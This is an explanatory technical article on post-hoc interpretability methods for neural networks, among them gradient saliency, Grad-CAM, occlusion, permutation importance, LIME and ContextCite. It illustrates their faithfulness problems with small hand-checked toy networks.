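# Post-hoc explanation of neural networks: feature importance, prototypes, influential training examples and activation maximisation

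## What it means to explain a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often millions or billions of them, which are set from examples during training. A trained network can label a photograph or score a loan application with high accuracy, but a person cannot tell from reading its numbers why one applicant passed and another failed. Post-hoc explanation tries to account for a trained network's behaviour without changing the network. The wider field is called interpretability or explainable AI, and its vocabulary is loose. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that researchers used "interpretability" to mean several different things, often without defining it.

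### The network as a function

Write the network as $f_\theta(x)$. The input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ is a list of numbers, and each element is a feature: a pixel, a word piece, a column of a table. The parameters $\theta$ are the numbers that training sets. The network consists of layers, each taking the output of the one before, so the whole is a nest of simpler functions, which Akhtar (2023), in *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling*, writes in essentially this form:

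$$f_\theta(x) = f_L(\theta_L, f_{L-1}(\theta_{L-1}, \dots f_1(\theta_1, x) \dots))$$

A typical neuron in a layer multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, $\text{ReLU}(a) = \max(0, a)$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron with inputs $x$, weights $w$ and bias $b$ then has the output, or activation, $h = \text{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b)$. Without the non-linear function, a stack of layers could only compute weighted sums of its inputs plus constants. A "unit" is any part of the network whose activation somebody studies. It may be a neuron, a channel (a group of neurons that apply the same weights at every position of an image) or a direction in a layer (a weighted combination of its neurons).

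In a classifier the last layer produces one number per class, the class score $f_c(x)$, also called a logit. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Training then needs a measure of error on each example, the loss $\ell$, and looks for the parameters that make the average loss over the $n$ training examples small:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x^{(i)}), y^{(i)}\big)$$

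Here $y^{(i)}$ is the correct answer for example $i$. For classifiers, the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) uses the example of a network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. For "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy", the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.91, so the loss is 0.09. For "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", it gives the correct label a probability of only 0.18, so the loss is 1.71.

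Many explanation methods use a gradient, which is a list of slopes, one for each number that is free to vary. The input gradient $\nabla_x f_c(x)$ holds the parameters fixed and gives the rate at which the score of class $c$ changes with each feature. The parameter gradient $\nabla_\theta\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y)$ holds the example fixed and gives the rate at which the loss on that example changes with each parameter. Training uses the parameter gradient to move $\theta$ repeatedly by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

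A model with a single parameter shows the difference between the input gradient and the parameter gradient. Suppose $f_\theta(x) = \theta x$ with $\theta = 3$ and $x = 2$, so that the output is 6. Raising $x$ to 2.1 raises the output to 6.3, so the input gradient is 3. If the correct answer is 5 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is $(6-5)^2 = 1$. Raising $\theta$ to 3.1 raises the loss to 1.44; for very small steps the slope is 4, which is the parameter gradient. The input gradient describes the trained function near one input. Methods that trace a prediction back to training data need the parameter gradient because it links the function to the examples that formed it.

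### Explaining afterwards, or building it in

A post-hoc method takes $f_\theta$ as given. The alternative is to constrain the model so that its own workings serve as the explanation, an approach called "intrinsic", "ante-hoc" or "inherently interpretable". A short decision tree is the classic case. A neural network example is the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts human-named concepts (such as wing colour, in a bird classifier) and then computes the class from those concepts alone. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) call a method intrinsic if it passes a causal test: its interpretable parts must lie on the path of the computation, so that altering them alters the output. The concept bottleneck model passes, but a heatmap that colours each pixel by its importance fails, because altering the heatmap does not change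 the network's output.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for building interpretability into models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), which focuses on decisions such as parole and medical treatment. She calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. She argues that simple models usually do about as well as complicated ones on tables of data with meaningful columns. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset, but being able to read the model, find errors in the data and try again improved performance significantly.

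Rudin also argues that explanations can misrepresent the model they explain. She uses "explanation" to mean a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate the complicated one. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original, so the surrogate must be wrong somewhere, and the user cannot tell where. A surrogate can also match the original's predictions while relying on different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS and, because that model depended on race, accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in such data, so a surrogate can use race even if the original uses only age and criminal history. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS uses only those two features.

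She adds that an accurate explanation may still give almost no information. In one of her illustrations, the heatmap of evidence that a photograph shows a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the heatmap of evidence that it shows a transverse flute. Both mark a region of the image without showing what the network does with it.

The argument about surrogates proves less than its wording suggests. An explanation can be incomplete without being false, and many post-hoc methods do not imitate the network at all. The input gradient, for example, is an exact property of the network. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) responds to some critics in medicine who hold that any match between a post-hoc explanation and the system's reasoning is a matter of chance. That claim cannot be right as it stands for a gradient, although a person can still draw the wrong inference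 from one.

The most recent version of the argument against relying on post-hoc methods came in August 2026 from Guide Labs, a developer of interpretable language models. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) accept that post-hoc methods can in principle succeed, but argue that standard training does not guarantee it, because the training objective rewards only prediction. For example, a gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the representation of an input word, whereas a person usually wants to know what the output would be without that word. The two agree only if the network is close to linear over that range, and ordinary training does not ensure this. Deleting the word creates a different problem, because if the training data never included texts with gaps, the network's output on such a text is extrapolation.

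Guide Labs' remedy is a language model called Steerling-8B. Its training hides words at random, so that a missing word is a normal input, and part of its computation runs through named concepts. Guide Labs reports average benchmark results within about 10% of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. These are the developer's own figures, and the claim that the performance loss stays small for much larger models is an extrapolation. The guarantee is also narrower than the paper's title suggests, because for training data the model retrieves passages similar to its output, and Guide Labs does not claim that those passages caused that output.

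Defenders of post-hoc work reply that most of the networks people need explained are already in use and were not designed to be explained. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), who side with neither camp in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, observe that firms prefer off-the-shelf general-purpose models, think about interpretability later, and usually lack the expertise to build an interpretable model themselves. Insurers and lenders are among those who turn to post-hoc explanations. The 2021 survey by Madsen and colleagues adds the courtroom, where a model may need explaining after the harm is done, so a better-designed successor would not help.

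None of this makes the explanations more accurate. Rudin would replace the network, and her case is strong where a replacement exists. She reports that a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS. Her case is much weaker for the most capable AI systems, which Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs say are also the least understood.

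Claims of built-in interpretability also need checking, and attention weights are the standard example of why. A language network uses these numbers to mix information from different positions in a text, and researchers long read them as a record of which words mattered. But earlier parts of the network may already have blended the words, so a large weight on one position need not mean that the word there was important. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, conclude that claims of inherent interpretability should face the same tests as other claims of interpretability.

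### Four questions

Post-hoc methods differ most in what they are for. Four questions cover the main families:

- *Which parts of the input mattered?* A network screens job applications, and an explanation marks the word "Woman" in "Member of Woman's Chess Club" as important to its recommendation. The example comes from Madsen and colleagues in their 2024 paper, and it would point to a potentially harmful bias. Methods that answer this question by giving each feature a number are feature attributions.
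- *Which examples are typical, or similar to this one?* A doctor learns that a network classed a tumour as malignant because, in the network's internal representation, it lies close to certain other tumours. Lipton compares this to the way doctors cite case studies in support of a treatment.
- *Which training examples shaped the prediction?* A spam filter blocks a genuine letter from a bank. Somebody wants to know which of the emails in the training data led to that, and whether the letter would have got through without them.
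- *What input does a part of the network respond to most?* Engineers at Google altered images so as to strengthen the activation of chosen units, and dog faces appeared all over the pictures. Lipton, who recounts the work, puts this down to the many animal photographs in the training data.

Similarity and influence are easy to confuse, but a training email may closely resemble the bank's letter and have had almost no effect on the filter's decision. The list could also be longer, since the 2021 survey includes methods that look for a change that would alter the prediction and methods that generate a written explanation.

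### Local or global, faithful or plausible

A local explanation concerns the network's output on one input, and a global explanation concerns its behaviour as a whole. If a lender's network rejects one applicant mainly because of existing debts, debt may still not be the most important feature overall. Generalising from one case is safer in a linear model, because each feature has the same weight for every input. In a deep network, the effect of changing a feature varies from input to input, and Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different heatmap. Methods that measure feature importance or identify influential training examples usually give local explanations. Activation maximisation looks for the input that most strongly activates a unit, so it isn't tied to a particular case, and a set of prototypes can summarise a whole dataset.

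An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computes, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate how much the two can differ with an invented system that highlights parts of a text. It highlights random content words when the network's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use it will make better decisions, because they can recognise an error from the highlighted punctuation, even though the highlighting never reflects what the network computed. So neither users' approval nor their success at a task measures faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending alongside a convincing but unfaithful explanation.

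They also doubt that any method will be faithful without exception, since an explanation simplifies and must lose something, and they would rather ask how faithful it is for a given network and range of inputs. The Guide Labs paper offers a definition that allows for degrees. It fixes a set of interventions, such as hiding a word, and a tolerance $\xi$. An attribution is faithful if it meets two conditions. Under *agreement*, the change in score that one predicts from the attribution must lie within $\xi$ of the change that one observes on making the intervention:

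$$|\Delta f_c - \widehat{\Delta f_c}| \le \xi$$

*Validity* requires training to have included inputs altered in that way. Anyone with access to a network can test agreement, but validity depends on how the network was trained, so no post-hoc method can add it later. Much of the Guide Labs verdict against post-hoc methods therefore follows from the definition. Someone who accepts agreement alone as the standard will be less pessimistic, but must still explain what an output on strange inputs means.

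### Two toy networks

It is easiest to judge an explanation of a network whose computation one already knows. Two networks small enough to check by hand serve the purpose. Each has two features and a single ReLU neuron, with weights picked by hand in place of training:

$$\text{either}(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

$$\text{both}(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

In "either", the neuron has weights of −1 and a bias of 1. It is active only while the features sum to less than 1, and the output is 1 minus its activation. In "both", the weights are 1 and the bias is −1, so the neuron stays at zero until the sum passes 1. On inputs of 0 and 1 the networks behave as the logical operations OR and AND:

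| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | either | both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The features can also take values between 0 and 1. "Either" equals the sum $x_1 + x_2$ until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. "Both" stays at 0 until the sum reaches 1, then rises with the sum. For instance, at $x_1 = x_2 = 0.25$, "either" is 0.5 and "both" is 0.

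## Importance as sensitivity: gradients and class activation maps

The input gradient can serve directly as a feature attribution. The importance of feature $x_i$ to class $c$ is then the slope

$$s_i = \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned this into a heatmap for image classifiers. Their reasoning starts from a linear score, $f_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where the size of each weight is a natural measure of how much its pixel counts. A deep network isn't linear, but close to a given image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it:

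$$f_c(x) \approx f_c(x_0) + \nabla_x f_c(x_0) \cdot (x - x_0)$$

The gradient takes the place of the weights.

### A slope for every pixel

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 features. Nudging each in turn would mean running the network about 150,000 times, but a single backward pass finds all the slopes. The network first computes the score as usual. The software then works back from the score to the pixels, multiplying the slopes that arrive at each layer by that layer's own slopes. The slopes of a weighted sum are its weights, and the slope of a ReLU is 1 if the neuron was active and 0 if it was not. Each pixel then has three slopes, one per colour channel. Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest in absolute value and draw it as brightness.

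These maps carry information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, although their network was trained with only image labels. With five guesses allowed per image, their error rate was 46.4%. The winner's was 29.9%, but its training used more than image labels.

### Saturation

On the input (1, 1), both toy networks output 1. The neuron in "either" receives $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$, so it is inactive and the gradient is (0, 0). The neuron in "both" receives $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, so it is active and the gradient is (1, 1).

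Both features matter to "either" at (1, 1), since the output falls from 1 to 0 if both drop to 0, but the gradient there is zero for each. The zeros mean only that a small change to one feature or the other doesn't change the output, because the function has levelled off, or saturated. A feature that the network never uses would also get a zero, so the gradient at a single input can't distinguish saturation from irrelevance. At (0.25, 0.25), where "either" has not yet levelled off, its gradient is (1, 1).

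At the input (1, 0), the features sum to exactly 1, which puts the ReLU at its corner, where it has no single slope. Simonyan and colleagues' rule treats a ReLU with an input of zero as inactive, so the gradient of "either" is again (0, 0). Yet setting $x_1$ to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0, so the gradient assigns no importance to the one feature that keeps the output up. Integrated gradients, a later method, averages the slopes along a path from a baseline to the input, partly to avoid this problem.

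### Noise and smoothing

Gradient heatmaps of photographs usually look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the background. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, acknowledge that the network might really depend on these scattered pixels, but they conjecture that the speckle arises because slopes fluctuate sharply with tiny changes to the image. To illustrate this, they gradually changed one image into another that looks identical to a person and tracked the slopes for a single pixel. The slopes changed a great deal, even though the network classified every image along the way correctly.

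*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), a study of how networks train, gives the conjecture some independent support. It shows that in plain ReLU networks with random weights, the correlation between gradients at different inputs shrinks as $1/2^L$ with the number of layers $L$, until the gradient resembles white noise. This result doesn't cover trained networks, so it makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't prove it.

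SmoothGrad's answer is to average the gradient over $n$ copies of the input, each with fresh random noise:

$$\hat{s}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_x f_c(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Smilkov and colleagues found that a noise level $\sigma$ of 10–20% of the range of pixel values gave the clearest maps on an ImageNet classifier, and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. They judged clarity by eye because they had no correct answer to compare with, so the clearer maps may be easier to read without being more faithful.

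Smoothing does little to fix saturation. In "either" at (1, 1), a noisy copy has a non-zero slope only if the noise pulls the sum of the features below 1. With 20% noise, that happens in about 2 of every 10,000 copies, so the smoothed gradient is about 0.0002 for each feature. The noise can also push copies outside the range of valid inputs. If features must lie between 0 and 1, about three quarters of the copies of (1, 1) have at least one feature outside that range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies such copies as a source of noise in SmoothGrad's maps.

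How a gradient map is drawn also affects what it shows. Smilkov and colleagues report that a few pixels have far larger slopes than the rest, and that a map can come out almost entirely black unless these are capped. Some methods multiply each slope by the pixel's value, which sharpens the picture. But if black is stored as 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the ball is what the network recognised. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions and that studies should report theirs alongside the heatmap. For gradient maps, this should include the noise level and whether the slopes were multiplied by pixel values.

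### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation gets sharp pictures by changing the backward pass itself. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, altered the rule at each ReLU. Let $a$ be the ReLU's input on the way forward and $R$ the slope that arrives on the way back. The ordinary gradient passes $R$ on if $a > 0$. Guided backpropagation also requires $R$ itself to be positive:

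$$R_{\text{guided}} = R \cdot \mathbb{1}[a > 0] \cdot \mathbb{1}[R > 0]$$

where each $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The aim was to drop neurons that lower the activation under study. Springenberg and colleagues state plainly that the result is not a true gradient but an "imputed version".

A small example shows the cost. Take four neurons, $h_1 = h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $h_3 = h_4 = \text{ReLU}(x_2)$, and two classes:

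$$f_A = 2h_1 - h_2 + 2h_3 - 3h_4, \qquad f_B = 2h_1 - 3h_2 + 2h_3 - h_4$$

For positive inputs, $f_A = x_1 - x_2$ and $f_B = x_2 - x_1$, so the classes are exact opposites. Their gradients, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), are opposites too. Guided backpropagation discards the negative weights, which distinguish the classes, and returns (2, 2) for both.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved a more general result for a three-layer image network with random weights. If the network has enough filters (small grids of weights that slide across the image), guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, whichever class is being explained. A filter that is active on a patch of the image tends to resemble that patch a little, and guided backpropagation averages many such filters with positive weights,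 which approximately recovers the patch. The ordinary gradient combines the same filters with randomly positive and negative weights, which produces noise.

The theorem does not directly apply to trained networks, so Nie and colleagues also tested VGG-16, a standard trained classifier, on a photograph of a tabby cat. The guided maps hardly changed when they chose a different class, while the gradient maps changed greatly. Later studies examined the same weakness by randomising a network's weights. A crisp outline of a cat in a guided map is therefore poor evidence that the network used the outline to classify the image as "cat".

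### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping, or CAM, gives up fine detail in exchange for a closer tie to the class. It works on convolutional networks, in which each channel produces a feature map, a grid of activations recording where in the image the channel's pattern occurs. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$ of the last convolutional layer. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks that collapse each map into a single number and then take a weighted sum of those numbers to get the class score. The collapsing step is an average, but they write it as a sum, which differs only by a constant factor. Exchanging the order of the two sums gives the heatmap:

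$$f_c = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}, \qquad M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}$$

The values in the map $M^c$ add up to the class score. Suppose that there are two channels:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \; w_1 = 2, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \; w_2 = -1$$

The map is then $\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$ and the score is 1. The top left corner raises the class score and the bottom right corner lowers it.

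CAM needs that particular final layer. Zhou and colleagues had to replace the ends of existing networks and retrain them, which in most cases cost 1–2% in classification performance. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need by using a gradient to find the weights. One backward pass, stopped at the chosen convolutional layer, gives the slope of the class score with respect to every activation there. Averaging the slopes over the $Z$ positions of a map gives the channel's weight:

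$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

In the two-channel example the score has slope 2 at every position of $A^1$ and slope −1 at every position of $A^2$, so the weights are the same as before. The final ReLU turns the map into

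$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom right corner, which lowered the score, now has the same value, 0, as the two corners that contributed nothing. The map adds up to 2, although the score is 1. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only evidence for the class, and they found that the maps located objects less well without the ReLU. They also map the evidence against the class by reversing the sign of the slopes, which here gives $\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$.

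Averaging the slopes can do more damage than the ReLU, because it treats a channel as equally important everywhere. Suppose a channel on a 2×2 grid has activation 1 at the top left and bottom right, and the next layer gives those positions weights of 4 and −2 and the other two positions weights of 0. The average slope is 0.5, so Grad-CAM marks both corners as equal evidence for the class, although the bottom right lowers the score. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) proposes multiplying each activation by its own slope before adding up the channels, which gives the correct values of 4 and −2. The paper proves that its maps reflect the locations the network used if the network ends in one fully connected layer (a layer with a separate weight for every position), and that Grad-CAM offers no such guarantee.

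All of these maps are coarse. VGG-16's last convolutional layer is a 14-by-14 grid, so each cell covers a 16-by-16-pixel square of an image 224 pixels wide. The smoothness of published maps comes from interpolation. Selvaraju and colleagues sharpen the map by multiplying it by the output of guided backpropagation, and call the result Guided Grad-CAM. They showed 43 people visualisations of photographs containing two kinds of object and asked which kind each visualisation depicted. People answered correctly 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation alone, which is no better than guessing between two options. Given Nie and colleagues' results, the fine detail in Guided Grad-CAM may come largely from the photograph.

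Coarse maps can still be useful. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network on pictures from an image search to tell doctors from nurses. It scored only 82% on a test set, and Grad-CAM showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Adding female doctors and male nurses, while keeping the number of images unchanged, raised accuracy to 90% on a more balanced test set. The map showed only where in the image the network was looking, so identifying gender as the problem also required the counts, the pattern of errors and the retraining.

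### Vision transformers and vision-language models

Many newer image systems are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token. To apply CAM methods, researchers arrange the tokens in a grid and treat them as feature maps. *TextCAM* (2025), which adds short text descriptions to the highlighted regions, does this but notes that the channel weights can be less stable in some transformers. Attention may also have mixed information between patches, so a bright cell does not necessarily mean that the patch beneath it mattered. Researchers must also choose a layer and decide what to do with any extra token that represents the whole image. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, an audit published in August 2026, examines this kind of methodological ambiguity.

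A vision-language model, which takes an image and text and writes a reply, computes a separate score for each word it produces, so each word has its own heatmap. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, compared several kinds of map on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model. They removed the pixels that each map ranked highest and measured how far the likelihood of the model's original caption fell, on a scale where 100 is the full image and 0 a blank one. Removing the top 30% of pixels according to Grad-CAM lowered the likelihood to 78. Using their own map, which adds up each image token's direct contributions to the word's score and uses no gradients, lowered it to 50. A method they did not design, which was built for transformers and propagates relevance backwards, also did much better than Grad-CAM, at 53.

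They then used their map in training, rewarding the model when the bright area fell inside a box that people had drawn around the relevant part of the image. They describe this as making the model's reasoning more faithful, but the reward measures agreement with human expectations, which is closer to plausibility. Because the map counts only direct contributions, training could in principle improve the map while the model still used other parts of the image indirectly.

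### Small changes and large ones

Slopes are the right measure of how a network responds to small changes in its input. Smilkov and colleagues note that adversarial examples, images altered imperceptibly so that a network misclassifies them, exploit the few pixels with very large slopes. A gradient map is therefore direct evidence of a network's vulnerability to such alterations.

When whole features are removed, the toy networks support the Guide Labs warning about gradients. In "both" at (1, 1), the gradients correctly predict that removing one feature lowers the output by 1, but they predict a drop of 2 from removing both, when the true drop is 1. In "either", they predict no drop from removing both, when the true drop is again 1.

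Selvaraju and colleagues measured the gap on 2,510 photographs by covering patches of each image and recording how the score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the Grad-CAM map, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation, was 0.254, against 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful, but a correlation of 0.254 is weak, so covering part of an image is a better way to find out how its removal affects the score.

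## Importance as the effect of removal: occlusion, permutation and local surrogates

Covering part of an input and running the network again measures the effect of removal directly, without any slopes. Let $r_i$ be the value that stands in for feature $i$ when it is absent, and let $x_{i \to r_i}$ be the input with that one value swapped in. The importance of the feature is then

$$\Delta_i = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{i \to r_i})$$

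This needs only the network's outputs, so it works on any model, even one whose parameters are secret.

With 0 standing for absence, removing one feature from "either" at (1, 1) leaves the output at 1, because the other feature is enough on its own, so the importances are (0, 0). The output of "both" falls from 1 to 0 whichever feature is removed, so the importances are (1, 1), which add up to twice the output. The gradients gave the same numbers, but removal also credits $x_1$ in "either" at (1, 0), which the gradient did not. Removing one feature at a time cannot detect redundancy, such as that in "either" at (1, 1), where removing both features lowers the output by 1. Shapley values deal with this by averaging over every possible set of removals.

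### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether an image classifier recognises an object or just its surroundings. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position as a heatmap. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. In a picture of a car, the most active channel of the last convolutional layer responded to some text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. A strong activation inside a network is therefore weak evidence about what decided the label. They show only three photographs, which is enough to establish that the classifier can locate objects but not how reliably.

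The size of the square matters. *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding* (2021), which studies networks that detect galaxies whose gravity bends the light of objects behind them, found that hiding a single pixel has a negligible effect. It masked whole rings around the centre of the image instead, because the light varies with distance from the centre. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares between 10 and 90 pixels wide and found 35 a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. A larger square can also detect redundant parts that a smaller one misses. Occlusion is also slow. Moving a 35-pixel square one pixel at a time across an image 224 pixels wide takes about 36,000 runs of the network, though larger steps reduce this.

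### Permutation importance

Occlusion explains one output. Permutation importance, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests (models that average many decision trees), measures how much a model's accuracy over a whole dataset depends on a feature:

1. Run the model on every example and compute the average loss.
2. Shuffle the values of feature $j$ among the examples, leaving the other features and the correct answers in place.
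3. Compute the average loss again and subtract the first result.
4. Repeat with fresh shuffles and take the average.

If $x^{(i)}_{\pi, j}$ is example $i$ with its shuffled value of feature $j$, one shuffle gives

$$\text{PI}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ \ell\big(f(x^{(i)}_{\pi,j}), y^{(i)}\big) - \ell\big(f(x^{(i)}), y^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

Suppose the dataset for "either" consists of the four inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the loss is the mean squared error. The correct answers are the network's own outputs, so the loss starts at 0. Swapping the $x_1$ values of (0, 0) and (1, 0) makes two of the four outputs wrong, which raises the loss to 0.5. Swapping those of (0, 1) and (1, 1) changes no outputs. The average loss over all possible shuffles is 0.25 for each feature, and it is the same for "both". So $x_1$ matters to "either" across the dataset, even though removing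 it at (1, 1) has no effect.

An importance score describes one trained model. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, point out that a variable may be important to one accurate model and unimportant to another. They propose reporting the range of scores across all models of a given type that predict well, and apply this to the role of race and sex in predicting re-arrest, using criminal records from Broward County, Florida.

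### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) returns to single predictions but removes many parts at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide the input into parts that a person can recognise. In a text these are words, and in an image they are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. A list $z'$ of ones and zeros records which parts stay. LIME draws many such lists at random, builds the altered input $z$ for each (greying out the missing superpixels, for instance), and runs the network on it. It then fits a simple surrogate $g$ to the results:

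$$\arg\min_{g}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

The weight $\pi_x$ makes samples close to the original input count more, where $D$ measures distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. The surrogate is a weighted sum of the entries of $z'$, and its coefficients are the attributions. The term $\Omega$ allows at most $K$ of them to be nonzero. Finding the best $K$ exactly is too hard, so LIME selects them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then refits those $K$ coefficients.

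Both toy networks at (1, 1) are small enough to use all four possible samples. Suppose that each removed feature multiplies a sample's weight by a fixed factor, and that the surrogate may use both features and a constant. The fitted weights are:

| Factor per removed feature | either | both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (distance ignored) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 0.25 | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.8) |
| close to 0 | close to (0, 0) | close to (1, 1) |

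With a factor near 0, LIME reproduces the results of removing one feature at a time, but with a factor of 1 it gives both networks the same explanation. The closeness setting therefore helps define what LIME measures, and drawing more samples can't show which setting to use.

LIME can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier that separated newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME showed that for one message the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that LIME can't use superpixels to explain why a model calls sepia-toned photographs "retro".

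Two runs of LIME on the same input can disagree because each draws its own random samples. Later tests do not support Ribeiro and colleagues' claim that weighting samples by closeness to the input makes the method "fairly robust to sampling noise". In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) used LIME to explain one prediction about a breast tumour 100 times, drawing 1,000 samples and selecting the top five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order changed. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to random sampling together with the lasso, which tends to select irrelevant features. Their method tests whether each choice of feature would probably be the same with a fresh sample, and draws more samples if not.

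Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, trace the instability on images to the closeness weights. With 20 superpixels, a default $\sigma$ of 0.25 and distance based on the number of superpixels removed, removing one superpixel cuts a sample's weight to about $10^{-7}$. Only about 2 samples in 100,000 have one or none removed, so almost all samples have negligible weight, and the penalty that keeps the surrogate's coefficients small dominates the fit. In their example, two runs of 16,384 samples each produced explanations with an overlap below 0.4, where 1 means identical. *GLIME* instead draws samples close to the input, which gives the same explanation in the limit but converges much faster. The figures depend on the distance measure, and one that grows more slowly as superpixels are removed would give less extreme weights.

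Tabular data gives LIME another source of randomness. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) describes how LIME sorts a column's values into bins, then draws a random value from within a bin to build each altered row. Fixing the random seed makes repeated runs agree, which hides the uncertainty but does not reduce it.

### Removing sentences from a prompt

The same procedure can show which parts of a document a language model used. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, treat each sentence of the supplied text as a part. They delete random sets of sentences and compute the probability $p$ that the model would still produce its original answer, or one chosen statement from it. They then fit a linear surrogate with the lasso, where $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ stays and 0 if it goes:

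$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

The method uses a logarithm because a weighted sum can fall outside the 0 to 1 range of a probability. Usually only a few sentences affect a statement, so a small number of runs is enough. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

A high score means that a sentence led the model to make its statement, not that the sentence supports the statement. If the model misreads a date, ContextCite should still give a high score to the sentence containing the date.

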